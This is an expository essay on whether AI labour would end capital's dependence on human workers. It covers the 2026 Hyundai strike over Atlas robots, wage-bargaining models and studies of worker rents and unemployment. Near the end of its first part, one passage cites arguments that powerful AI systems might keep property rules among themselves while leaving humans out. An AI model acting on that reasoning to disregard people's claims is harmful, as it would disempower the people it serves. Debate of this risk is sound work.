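# Capital's dependence on human labour, and whether AI labour would end it

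## The argument and its terms

Economists and political theorists have long written about capital's dependence on human labour. Factories, farms and offices produce little without people to run them, and many writers hold that this limits what owners can do, because owners who need workers have to offer them something. That limit might not last if artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work.

A dispute at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, contained most of the elements of the argument in the summer of 2026. In June more than 86 percent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. They wanted a bonus worth 30 percent of the previous year's net profit and a guarantee of jobs and working conditions before the arrival of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Hyundai's subsidiary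 Boston Dynamics. Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. Between July and 21 August the union stopped work 15 times, for 60 hours in all. According to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (roughly $1.6 billion) in sales because of the strikes.

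Four days after the last and longest stoppage, the company conceded on pay. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) lists a 4.1 percent rise in base pay, a bonus of 400 percent of base pay and 500 new technical jobs by 2028. The union got much less on robots, with the two sides to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses. Choi (2026) reported in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* that members accepted the deal with 61.55 percent of the votes cast.

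Hyundai negotiates wages every year, so nobody outside the talks can say how much it would have paid without the strikes. A good year is not the obvious explanation, because second-quarter operating profit had fallen 20.8 percent, according to The New Indian Express' *Hyundai reaches tentative deal with workers after strikes* (2026). The union used Hyundai's current need for its members' work to bargain over machines that may eventually do that work, and it won immediate cash and a promise of talks about the future.

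### The premises

Put generally, the argument runs as follows.

1. Firms need human labour to produce.
2. Workers can withhold that labour, singly by quitting or together by striking.
3. Owners of capital therefore concede wages, working conditions and, in the longer run, political rights.
4. AI labour would replace what workers withhold.
5. The mutual need of owners and workers has helped to hold up arrangements that rest on property.
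6. Those arrangements therefore become less durable once the need is gone.

Steps 3 and 6 are conclusions, and the others are claims about the world. A reader can accept the first three steps without accepting any of the rest.

The Hyundai example illustrates the part of step 3 about wages and conditions, but not the part about political rights, because an employer cannot grant anyone a vote. That part rests on the state's dependence on people. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people might slowly lose influence to AI, argues that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

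Step 4 has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, AI takes over every job, so workers have no labour left to withhold. The online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* takes this view. It argues that machines have made one person's work worth a thousand times what it was, but workers have stayed essential because a thousand times zero workers is still zero. An AI that replaces workers would end this dependence and make strikes pointless, because "you can't withdraw labour no one wants". On the weak reading, AI need only be good enough to stand in for the people who strike. That would be enough to hurt a union at one firm, but hardly enough for step 6, which concerns a whole society.

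The argument also depends heavily on how much mutual need "helped" to keep property secure (step 5). If law, habit and force keep it secure almost entirely on their own, the end of mutual need changes little. The conclusion that the arrangement would be "less durable" is modest, because an arrangement can lose one of its supports and still last a long time on the others.

### The basic terms

In this argument, labour is the mental or physical work that people do for an employer in return for a wage, such as a welder's shift or an accountant's month. Capital is productive assets other than people, such as a welding line and the factory around it. Owners of capital range from a founder with a controlling stake to a pension fund. AI labour is work that an AI system does in a person's place, alone or through a machine, such as settling customer complaints or fitting car doors with a robot. AI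 systems run on compute, which means computing resources such as the chips in a data centre. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do, so a system that could run an accounts office but not a hospital ward would not qualify.

A bakery can illustrate the terms used to describe bargaining. Suppose the owner of an oven and a baker together make bread worth $300 a day after the cost of ingredients. If they fail to agree, the baker can drive a van for $100 a day and the owner can rent out the oven for $80. These amounts are their outside options, or what each gets without a deal. The surplus is what the deal produces beyond both outside options, which is $300 − $100 − $80 = $120. Any wage between $100 and $220 leaves both better off than no deal. The wage within that range depends on bargaining power, the ability to get better terms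 by credibly threatening to withhold something. If the baker gets $150 but would have stayed for $100, the extra $50 is worker rent, which is pay above the least a worker would accept for the job.

If the owner can use an AI-run baking machine that would earn $180 a day without the baker, the owner's outside option rises from $80 to $180 and the surplus shrinks to $20. The most the owner would pay falls from $220 to $120, even though the baker is as skilled as before. If the machine earned more than $200, no wage would suit both sides, and the baker would drive the van instead.

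Stoppage power is the ability of workers in key positions to halt production. It gives their threats force whether or not their skills are scarce. For example, a few dozen signallers can stop a railway even if a replacement could learn the job in weeks.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another as their relative price changes. If robot hours become 10 percent cheaper relative to human hours, and firms respond by using 20 percent more robot hours for each human hour, the elasticity is about 2. Two inputs are gross substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, illustrates complements with hammers and hands. Hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them. Trammell and Patel think this is why the rich have so far been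 unable to accumulate capital without also raising the value of labour. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. A country that earns $100 billion and pays $60 billion of it for work has a labour share of 60 percent.

Three more terms concern ownership. A property right is a respected or enforced claim to use an asset, exclude others from it and transfer it. The deed to a house gives its holder such a right only as long as neighbours, courts and police honour it. Expropriation is taking an asset from its owner without full payment, as when a government seizes a mine worth $1 billion and pays $200 million. A rentier is someone who lives on income from owning assets rather than from work, such as a retiree living on dividends.

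### Masters and workmen

Adam Smith thought that owners and workers needed each other, but not equally. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776, book I, chapter 8), he argues that masters will usually win a dispute over wages. They are fewer, so they combine more easily, and the law of his day forbade only the workmen to combine. Above all, masters can wait longer, because a landlord or manufacturer could live for a year or two on what he had already put by, whereas many workmen could not last a week without employment and few could last a month. Smith allows that in the long run the workman may be as necessary to the master as the master is to him, but "the necessity is not so immediate".

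He made a large exception for places where workers are scarce, because employers there bid against one another and workers don't need to band together. His evidence was New York, where common labourers earned more than in London even though England was the richer country.

In Smith's passage, bargaining power depends over weeks on who has savings, and over years on whether either side can do without the other. Unions and the legal right to strike have since changed the short-term balance a good deal. Hyundai's 15 stoppages averaged four hours each, so the company lost production of 55,200 cars without anyone having to go a month without work. AI labour would affect the long-term balance, which is the part of Smith's account that favoured the workmen. Savings or a strike fund let workers hold out, but holding out doesn't help them if their employer no longer needs them.

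### A lower wage, a lower share, less power

Discussions of AI and work often treat lower wages, a lower labour share and less bargaining power as the same outcome, though any one can happen without the other two.

Suppose an island's whole income comes from one pottery. Ten potters together make goods worth $1,000 a day and earn $60 a day each, so the labour share is 60 percent. The amount of production that a walkout would stop is a rough measure of the potters' bargaining power.

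| Situation | Output per day | Wage per potter | Labour share | Output a walkout would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | $60 | 60% | All |
| The clay runs poor | $500 | $30 | 60% | All |
| A better kiln arrives | $2,000 | $60 | 30% | All |
| Robots stand ready, unused | $1,000 | $60 | 60% | None |

When the clay gets worse, everyone's income halves, including the owner's. The potters are worse off, but their share of the total is the same and the owner needs them as much as before.

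The better kiln doubles output while a contract holds wages at $60, so the labour share halves even though each potter earns the same as before. If anything, the potters' bargaining position has improved, because a day's strike now costs the owner $1,400 in profit instead of $400. They may win higher wages when the contract runs out.

In the last row, the owner has arranged for robots that could replace the potters the next morning at the same cost. No robot has made a pot yet, and wages and the labour share have not changed, but the potters can no longer credibly threaten to stop production.

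The loss of bargaining power, in the last row, matters most for step 3, because the concessions in that step depend on what workers can threaten, not on what they currently earn. This makes the argument awkward to test, since neither healthy wages nor a falling labour share shows whether workers still have leverage. Hyundai's union bargained over Atlas in a year of rising pay, two years before the robot's planned start in Georgia, which makes sense if the union fears losing bargaining power.

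### Whose property is in question

"Arrangements that rest on property" covers two groups of people, whose troubles would come from different directions.

One group is the owners of capital, who would face a population they no longer employ. A factory's neighbours now earn their living there, so they have their own reason to want it left alone. If it employs nobody, they lose no wages when a government taxes it heavily or takes it over. Owners are more exposed to such measures than their wealth suggests. In a comment under *The benevolence of the butcher*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that nearly everything capitalists have is legal title and the expectation that law enforcement will settle disputes in their favour.

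The other group is ordinary people who would live off assets once no one will buy their labour. They would be rentiers with little wealth and no labour to withhold, and they would depend on whoever runs the AI systems, the courts and the army to keep honouring their claims. Patel, in an essay of his own, says that humanity's entire stake in the future would then rest on the survival of today's laws, contracts and property rights. He compares people in that position to retirees. An American with a six-figure salary hands over roughly 20 percent of it to the old, not out of special love for them but because paying is easier than the alternatives. A critic replying to the essay objected that groups seem rarely, if ever, to keep their political power after losing all their economic power, and gave the European aristocracy as the example. Retirees also vote, and most have working relatives, so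 the comparison supports Patel's case more than a society with no workers would.

For most of the world this second position is still hypothetical. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) find that 27 percent of people have more than $100 a year in income from capital, which includes interest, dividends, rents and private pensions. That share is up from 12 percent around the start of the century, but $100 a year is far too little to live on. Most people would have to acquire assets before keeping them became a concern. Some proposals would give people assets that provide bargaining power as well as income. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving each citizen a key to a portion of compute that only that person could activate or lease, as a counterpart to the worker's power to withhold work.

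The two groups' interests can conflict. A steep tax on capital that funded an income for everyone would weaken the first group's claims to support the second. A worker with a small pension fund belongs partly to both groups.

### Who accepts the argument

The argument has supporters in both the AI industry and academia. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy's ultimate backstop is the economy's need for the population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that need goes. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats the argument as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. Carvalho (2025), *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects capable AI and humanoid robots to break the "mutual dependency" of capital and labour and leave elites with a motive to undo reforms such as public education. *Position*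 (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, applies the same reasoning to governments, which would have less incentive to serve citizens once their revenue came from AI. Those who reject the argument object to different parts of it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson doubted step 4 in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. According to Carvalho, they expected AI to lower many people's wages without creating a workless future. That was partly a forecast about the technology, and it now looks dated, since Amodei describes models going in two years from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that such forecasts conflate separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Christiano grants that labour will lose its economic value in the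 long run but rejects the conclusion, because he does not believe that labour's 60 percent share of income is the main reason American democracy holds. Others dispute step 6 for a world in which AI systems themselves hold much of the power. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that such systems would keep the existing property rules as long as they would lose more than they gained by switching to different ones. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that AIs could keep a rule of law among themselves that left people out, much as people never respected the property of the dodo.

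## How scarce workers get a share of the surplus

Economists have two explanations for a high wage, and only one of them gives the worker any power.

In a competitive market, scarcity raises workers' marginal product, the value of what one more worker adds. Suppose a town's electricians take the most valuable jobs first. If there are ten electricians, the least valuable job they do is worth $60 an hour to the customer. If there are only five, they do fewer jobs, and the least valuable is worth $100. Customers bid against one another until the going rate is $100, much as Smith's New York employers bid up the pay of common labourers. An electrician can't hold out for $120, because the customer can hire another for $100, and a customer can't get a lower rate by threatening to cancel, because the electrician can fill the hour with another job. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning US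 think tank, describes workers and employers in this model as "equally powerless".

Bargaining theory deals with cases where both sides would lose by parting, as the baker and the oven's owner would. Either side can then change the wage by threatening to leave, because leaving would hurt the other.

### The bargaining wage

The usual formula comes from the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem:

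w = b + β(y − b − v)

Here w is the wage, y is what the worker and the firm produce together, b is the worker's outside option, and v is the profit the firm would make without this worker. The worker gets b, the least they would accept, plus a share β (beta) of the surplus, y − b − v. The baker earned $150 a day and could have earned $100 driving a van, so they were getting $50 of a $120 surplus, and β was about 0.42.

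Nash's wage is the one that maximises (w − b)^β × (y − w − v)^(1−β), a weighted product of the worker's and the firm's gains. With β at one half, the worker and the firm split the surplus evenly. Economists get nearly the same answer from a game in which the two sides take turns proposing a wage and each refusal carries a small risk that talks collapse (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018, *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*). If the worker proposes first and the risk is 10 percent, the worker gets about 53 percent of the surplus, and the share approaches half as the risk shrinks.

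Suppose y is 100, b is 40 and β is 0.5. The wage then depends on how well the firm could do without the worker.

| Firm's profit without the worker (v) | Surplus | Wage | Firm's profit with the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

When v is 60, there is no surplus. The worker earns no more than they could elsewhere, and the firm is equally well off whether or not they stay. If v were any higher, no wage would be acceptable to both.

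Suppose the 50 in the middle row is what the firm could earn with a machine in the worker's place. Having that option cuts the wage from 70 to 45, even if the firm never uses the machine and the worker produces as much as before. The potters whose employer had robots standing by were still earning $60 a day, but by this formula they would earn less once their pay came up for negotiation. The machine would not change wages in a competitive market where the firm could hire any number of people at 40 and make 60 from each, because the firm would make only 50 by using the machine instead.

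How much an idle machine matters depends on what happens when one side refuses an offer. In the turn-taking game, a refusal can end the relationship, so both sides always take their outside options into account. If a refusal only wasted time, and both sides were equally impatient, they would split the whole 100 evenly, and an outside option would matter only if it was worth more than 50. A machine worth 45 to the firm would then not change the split. The formula therefore fits best where a dispute could end with the worker gone.

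### Where the surplus comes from

If a firm could instantly hire an equally good replacement for a worker at a wage of 40, it would make 60 without that worker, as in the last row of the table. The competitive wage is therefore a special case of the formula, in which there is no surplus to split.

Anything that makes a worker slow or expensive to replace creates a surplus. If finding and training a successor costs 20, v falls from 60 to 40 and the wage rises from 40 to 50. Part of that cost comes from the search, including the weeks when the job is empty, and part from training. Much of what a successor has to learn may be useful only inside one firm, such as which customers pay late or how to keep an old machine running. That knowledge raises the worker's output there without raising the wage another employer would offer.

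Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, report that surveyed firms typically put the cost of hiring and training someone at around one month's pay, but think such surveys miss much of the cost. A new worker takes time to learn what nobody has written down, and the firm takes time to find out whether the worker suits the job. The firm may also have to pay its remaining staff more to keep them.

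The argument so far concerns one worker at a time, but workers are harder to replace as a group. A restaurant that could replace any one of its cooks within a week might be unable to replace all of them that quickly, which is part of why strikes work. Replacing labour as a whole has been harder still, because the replacement for a person has nearly always been another person.

### A firm that bargains with each worker in turn

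In a firm with several workers, each worker's presence affects what the others can ask for. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) models a firm that negotiates with its workers individually. Either side can reopen a wage at any time before production starts. The firm cannot bring in outsiders before then, for example because training them takes too long. In each negotiation, the firm and the worker evenly split the gain from staying together.

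In one of their examples, a single worker produces 6, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. With one worker, the firm pays 4, halfway between 6 and 2, and keeps 2. Hiring the second worker raises the firm's profit, even though they add 1 and cost at least 2, because their presence cuts the first worker's pay by more than 40 percent. With two workers, neither can do the firm much harm by leaving, since it would lose only 1 unit of output and have to pay the remaining worker 4 again. The firm and each worker evenly split the gain from avoiding this, so each worker earns 7/3, or about 2.33. The firm then pays 4.67 in wages out of an output of 7, and its profit rises from 2 to 2.33.

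This logic is ultimately bad for workers. Stole and Zwiebel show that the firm keeps hiring until the wage falls roughly to the workers' outside option. The firm also prefers equipment with which the first few workers produce most of the output and the last ones add little, even when other equipment would be more efficient. Training costs don't give workers a lasting gain either, because the firm and the worker each bear half of them, and the worker's higher pay afterwards only makes up for the worker's half.

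Workers can sometimes recover part of the loss by bargaining together. If two workers have no outside option, and the first produces 4 while the second adds 2, then by Stole and Zwiebel's formulas they get a total of 2.67 when they negotiate separately and 3 when they negotiate as a union. If the second worker added more than the first, as when a job needs two people, they would get more by negotiating separately.

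Wolinsky (1996), in *A Theory of the Firm with Non-Binding Employment Contracts*, finds a similar source of bargaining power in a model where firms and workers repeatedly renegotiate. When a worker quits, the firm loses that worker's contribution and is also in a weaker position to bargain with those who remain.

Brügemann and colleagues later found a mistake in the published version of Stole and Zwiebel's paper, *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996), which justifies the wages their model predicts with a game in which the firm bargains with workers one at a time. In that game, workers who bargain early get more than those who bargain late. An extra dollar for an early worker costs the firm less than a dollar, because it then pays the later workers less. Wages become equal if the game is changed so that a worker who rejects the firm's offer goes to the back of the queue.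 The firm has an incentive to hire too many people in both games, but the incentive is stronger in the original.

As Stole and Zwiebel say, their model suits small firms and key staff, because a warehouse worker at a large company rarely negotiates alone. They also assume that employers can't replace workers quickly. But the model does explain why an employer might keep more workers or machines than production requires.

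### Employers with few rivals

An employer can need its workers and still pay them poorly. Under monopsony, an employer has few rivals for its workers and holds most of the power. The economist Joan Robinson introduced the term in the early 1930s, according to Equitable Growth's *A primer on monopsony power*.

Suppose a quarry employs ten people at $20 an hour and would have to offer $21 to attract an eleventh. If everyone gets the same rate, the eleventh worker costs the quarry $31 an hour: their own $21 plus an extra dollar for each of the other ten. The quarry will not hire them even if they would add $30 an hour to its revenue. It stays smaller than it would be in a competitive market, and its workers earn less than they add.

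The quarry can hold down wages even if it is not the only employer in the valley. The Economic Policy Institute draws on the economist Alan Manning, who argued in 2003 that the ordinary cost of changing jobs is enough to give employers this power. A worker who leaves may have to find new childcare, switch health insurance and lose the company of friends. These costs lower b in the wage formula. If leaving costs the worker 20, b falls from 40 to 20 and the wage falls from 70 to 60, even if the firm has no substitute for the worker. High unemployment also lowers b, which lets employers threaten workers in turn.

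The same kind of friction can therefore help either side. Workers have more bargaining power when they would take a long time to replace, and less when they would need a long time to find another job.

Employers' power over wages looks large. Estimates collected in *Monopsony power in the labor market* typically imply that wages would rise 15 to 50 percent if firms lost this power. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, warns that many such estimates imply implausibly high profit margins, though he thinks more realistic assumptions about hiring could resolve the problem. He also notes that a wage below the worker's marginal product does not always indicate inefficiency.

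Monopsony weakens the inference that capital will make concessions to workers because it depends on their labour. The quarry's owner needs the ten workers and would gladly employ more, but concedes little because the workers have no good alternative jobs.

The Economic Policy Institute goes further and argues that technology has mostly been an excuse for low pay. It blames policies that weakened workers, such as letting the minimum wage erode, and thinks AI is unlikely to threaten wages directly. That may be a fair account of American pay since 1979, but in the wage formula technology also affects workers' power, because a machine that raises v weakens the worker's position whatever the law on unions or minimum pay.

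### What happens when a worker dies

These theories differ on what happens to the remaining workers' pay when someone leaves a firm. If the firm can easily hire a replacement, their pay doesn't change, but if replacement is costly, they become more valuable to the firm and may be paid more. Ordinary resignations are poor evidence, since people often quit because of something happening at the firm, which could itself affect pay.

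Jäger and colleagues instead used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths of full-time workers under 65, at firms with between 3 and 30 full-time employees. They excluded anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so that the deaths were probably unexpected. They compared each firm with a similar one where a worker of the same age, sex, education and pay bracket had not died.

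In the year after a worker's death, coworkers earned on average €187 more than they otherwise would have, a rise of 0.66 percent. Over five years, the extra pay for all coworkers together came to €4,241, about 13 percent of the dead worker's annual salary. Firms made an average of 0.40 extra hires in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third, less than one full replacement in total.

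Coworkers became slightly more likely to stay, whereas more of them should have left if they had demanded higher pay because the workplace had become sadder or seemed more dangerous. Longer hours are harder to rule out as a cause of the pay rise, because the main records distinguish only full-time from part-time work. After allowing for a plausible amount of extra work, less than half of the pay rise remained.

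From these responses they estimated that replacing a worker costs a firm 65 to 278 percent of a year's salary. The lowest figure is the one that allows for longer hours. The estimates depend heavily on the model, and one seemingly reasonable change to its assumptions raises the cost to 440 percent and makes the market wage negative. But even the lowest figure is several times the month's pay that surveys suggest. Estimated costs were roughly twice as high where few local workers had the relevant skills, although the underlying differences in coworkers' pay were not statistically significant.

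The workers in this study were costly to replace, though far from irreplaceable, and they received an estimated quarter or so of their replacement cost as extra pay. The model behind this estimate assumes that the firm sets pay and workers only decide whether to stay. Jäger and colleagues found that a bargaining model like Stole and Zwiebel's would predict similar results, so we cannot tell from the pay rises whether anyone made a threat.

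The gains went mainly to people who could take over some of the dead worker's tasks, because losing a substitute improved their position. Coworkers in the same broad occupation got €224 more in the first year, compared with about €152 for other coworkers. The estimated effect of a manager's death on pay in other occupations was negative but imprecise. An earlier version of the study, by Jäger and Heining, also found pay cuts in other occupations after the death of a highly skilled or specialised worker, since losing someone they depend on makes workers' own work less valuable.

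### Who gains when a firm wins a patent

Patents provide a second test because a patent makes a firm richer without changing its staff. It raises y, the value of what a worker and the firm produce together. If the firm could easily replace the worker, it would earn the same extra money with someone else, so v would rise by the same amount and the wage would not change. Only workers whose departure would cost the firm part of the gain can claim a share of it.

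*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used tax records to follow pay and profits at 9,732 American firms that had applied for a first patent. The median firm had 17 employees. The study compared firms whose application the patent office initially allowed with firms in the same technical field and application year whose application it initially rejected. Most patents are worth little, so the researchers predicted each application's value from details such as the number of countries where the firm had filed it, and concentrated on the top fifth. Allowing a less valuable application had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that the successful firms were simply doing better already.

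An initial allowance for a valuable patent application raised a firm's surplus by about $12,400 per worker per year and pay by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. Surplus here means operating profit plus pay, which is broader than the surplus in the wage formula.

Workers shared these gains very unevenly. Employees who were at the firm in the year of the application and stayed got about $7,800 more a year, or 61 cents per dollar of surplus. New hires and people who had left got no detectable increase. The estimates by position and sex were as follows.

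| Group | Rise in annual pay after a valuable allowance |
|---|---|
| Top quarter of the firm's pay scale | about $8,100 |
| Bottom three quarters | none detectable |
| Inventors | about $16,900 |
| Other employees | about $2,200 |
| Men | about $5,900 |
| Women | none detectable |

Pay for company officers, mostly senior executives, rose enough to account for the whole average increase. Some of the gains therefore went to managers rather than ordinary workers, and a few of the people who gained may have owned part of the firm. Women who stayed may have gained a little, but the estimate is imprecise.

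Kline and colleagues found no sign in newcomers' previous earnings that the firms had started to hire better people. The groups whose pay rose most also became the most likely to stay. This suggests that the increase was worker rent, since workers paid only the least they would accept would have had no new reason to stay.

Kline and colleagues first concluded that established workers captured 73 percent of what it would cost to replace them, and that this cost was about 1.1 times a new hire's annual pay. The *Corrigendum to "Who Profits from Patents?"* (2021) fixes an algebra error behind both numbers, putting the share at 35 percent and the cost at 2.29 times a new hire's pay. Combined with the estimate that established workers receive 61 cents of each dollar of surplus, the corrected figures imply an impossible value for how strongly demand for the firm's product responds to its price.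 The researchers think the workers' true share of surplus is probably lower than 61 cents. Lower values avoid this problem and put replacement costs between 1.32 and 2.29 times a new hire's pay.

New hires at these firms earned much less than established staff, so the 2.29 figure is only about 1.3 years of an established worker's salary, well within the range from the German deaths. Both studies find that small firms would pay a lot to avoid losing an established employee, and that the employee gets well under half of that in wages. In the American firms, a large majority of the staff got no measurable share of the patent's value.

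## Unemployment as a means of discipline

Workers who are easy to replace still have some power if they can easily find another job. A restaurant might be able to replace a waiter in a day, but the waiter needn't put up with a bullying manager if the café next door is hiring. Many writers have concluded that capital needs some unemployment, because people who fear for their jobs ask for less and work harder.

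### Marx's reserve army

Marx made the best-known version of this claim in *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, chapter 25 of the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He starts with a case that favours workers. Owners reinvest part of their profits, and as long as each new mill has the same mix of machines and workers as the old ones, demand for labour grows as fast as capital. Demand eventually exceeds the supply of workers, and wages rise. If higher wages cut deeply into profits, owners invest less, and wages fall back.

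Usually, though, the new mill has more machines. In Marx's example, capital triples from £6,000 to £18,000, but the share spent on wages falls from half to a fifth, so the wage bill rises only from £3,000 to £3,600. Owners also replace worn-out equipment with machines that need fewer workers. The people they no longer need join what Marx calls the industrial reserve army, which includes the unemployed, the half-employed and farm labourers ready to move to town.

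Marx illustrates this with English farms in the 1850s. War, railways, factories and mines drew labourers away, and weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings. Economists of the day thought higher wages led workers to have more children, who would grow up to compete for work and bring wages back down. That would have taken most of a generation. According to Marx, the farmers instead brought in more machinery and soon had more labourers than they needed.

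The reserve of unemployed workers holds down the wage demands of people in work, even in a boom, because others want their jobs. It also makes them accept longer hours and harder work. Employers then need fewer people, so the reserve grows.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the unemployed can push wages down only by taking jobs, which reduces their number. Marx's argument therefore requires machinery to put people out of work about as fast as hiring takes them on. That has not always happened, since rich countries had very little unemployment towards the end of the postwar boom.

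### Why business might oppose full employment

Unemployment might persist for political reasons even where machinery does not sustain it. In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki wrote that most economists agreed a government could secure full employment by borrowing and spending. Profits would rise along with employment, yet big business had opposed such spending throughout the 1930s in the United States, in France and in Germany before Hitler.

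Kalecki gave three reasons why business leaders opposed government spending to create jobs. When jobs depend on private investment, a government has to avoid anything that might upset business confidence, and owners lose this power over the government once it can create jobs itself. Business leaders also disliked how the money would be spent. Public investment might spread into industries they owned, and subsidies for ordinary people's consumption offended the principle that people should earn their bread, "unless you happen to have private means".

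Kalecki's third reason was that lasting full employment would weaken discipline. Workers would no longer fear being sacked and would grow more confident, and strikes would cause political tension. He thought firms would mostly pass higher wages on in prices, which would hurt rentiers rather than employers. But he believed business leaders valued order in the factory and political stability more than profits.

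He therefore expected a "political business cycle", in which business would tolerate public spending during a slump, but employers and rentiers would together press the government to cut its deficit in the boom that followed, and unemployment would return. His example was the American slump of 1937–38, which followed a sharp cut in the deficit. Nazi Germany was the exception. Business did not oppose public spending there, because a regime that suppressed unions and ran concentration camps did not need unemployment to keep workers in line.

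Kalecki inferred these motives from what business leaders opposed, and he granted that their experts might believe their own economic arguments. An industrialist who sincerely feared public debt would have opposed the same policies. The theory also requires owners to act together, since no single firm can do much to change the national unemployment rate.

### The wage that keeps people working

Unemployment can discipline workers even if nobody intends it to. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, assume that employers cannot perfectly observe how hard people work. If everyone could immediately find an equally good job, dismissal would cost workers nothing and they would all shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others, to make its jobs worth keeping. They cannot all pay more than each other, but the higher wages reduce hiring,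 and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly.

A worker will not shirk as long as the wage satisfies this condition:

w ≥ w̄ + e + (e/q)(s/u + r)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example, per year |
|---|---|---|
| w | the wage | – |
| w̄ | income while unemployed, such as benefits | 20 |
| e | what the effort costs the worker, in money | 10 |
| q | the rate at which the firm catches a shirker | 0.5 |
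| s | the rate at which jobs end for other reasons | 0.2 |
| u | the unemployment rate | 5% or 10% |
| r | the interest rate, or how heavily workers discount the future | 0.05 |

A worker who shirks saves effort worth e a year but is dismissed at rate q. They will work only if losing the job would leave them worse off by at least e/q, which is 20 here. The longer a dismissed worker would be unemployed, the less extra pay this requires. With these numbers, the average spell of unemployment is about 14 weeks when the unemployment rate is 5 percent, and the required wage is 111. At 10 percent, the average spell is about 29 weeks and the required wage is 71. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit.

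If effort were guaranteed, workers would accept a wage of 30, which compensates them for their lost benefits and their effort. The rest of the wage is worker rent, which is 81 at 5 percent unemployment and 41 at 10 percent. Nobody in this model has a rare skill or is costly to replace, so the rent comes entirely from the employer's need to motivate workers it can't watch.

Marx would agree that low unemployment raises wages, but his unemployed compete for other people's jobs. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model they can't, because even if an unemployed person would work for 60, no employer would trust them to work hard at that wage. The model also avoids Samuelson's objection, since the unemployed can't shrink the pool by undercutting those in work. High wages, rather than machinery, create the pool, and the prospect of weeks without pay restrains workers whether or not anyone is waiting to take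 their place.

Shapiro and Stiglitz don't claim that this is the main cause of unemployment. The workers in their model are identical and have no reputations, so a dismissal carries no stigma. In practice, someone who has a career to protect or would face an expensive move has other reasons to keep a job, and for many people the penalty for dismissal is a worse job rather than unemployment. Shapiro and Stiglitz think the model fits low-paid manual work best.

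### The American labour market after the pandemic

American employers struggled to find staff as the economy reopened after the pandemic, and low-paid workers did unusually well. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) found that the 10th-percentile wage, below which a tenth of workers earn, rose 7.8 percent after inflation between January 2020 and June 2023, while higher wages grew less. The gap between high and low earners had widened since 1980, and this reversed about a third of that increase.

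To test whether scarce labour was responsible, they compared states, measuring labour market tightness by unemployment and by how often people moved straight from one job to another. In 2021–2023, a labour market one standard deviation tighter was associated with about 5 percentage points of extra annual wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. For everyone else, the estimate was about 2 points and could have been due to chance.

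The relative gains of young workers without a college education came entirely from people who changed employers. Those who stayed generally saw their pay fall behind inflation. Workers seem to have gained by leaving rather than by threatening to leave. These young workers also seem to have become more likely to leave a job because of low pay, though most of those estimates are imprecise. Heise, Pearce and Weber (2024), in *Wage Growth and Labor Market Tightness*, compared many indicators and reached a compatible result with different measures. Wage growth most closely followed the quit rate and the number of vacancies per job seeker, including job seekers who already had work.

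This fits poorly with the no-shirking theory, which predicts that employers in a tight market must also pay more to motivate the workers who stay. But the test is imperfect. Aboobaker and Skott (2025) point out in *The Recent Compression of US Wage Inequality* that, by Autor and colleagues' own measure, the market was on average about as tight in 2021–2023 as in 2015–2019.

Aboobaker and Skott accept that labour-market tightness affects pay but think it explains only part of the narrowing of the wage gap. The gap was already narrowing quickly in the first half of 2021, when the labour market was slacker than in 2019 by the usual measures. They put more weight on the upheaval of reopening and on government support. In 2020 a federal supplement of $600 a week raised benefits for the median unemployed worker to 145 percent of previous pay, which is a large rise in w̄ in the no-shirking condition.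 Stimulus cheques and savings let people be choosier about jobs after the extra benefits ended. Autor and colleagues considered such payments but gave them a smaller role. A federal programme also can't easily explain why low pay rose faster in tighter states.

Aboobaker and Skott note that the profit share rose in the same period. The top 1 percent's share of income also rose, from 18.2 percent in 2020 to 20.7 percent in 2023, while the bottom half's share fell from 13.7 to 13.4 percent. Low-paid workers gained relative to better-paid workers, but there is no sign that they gained relative to capital. This is consistent with Kalecki's expectation that profits would be higher near full employment.

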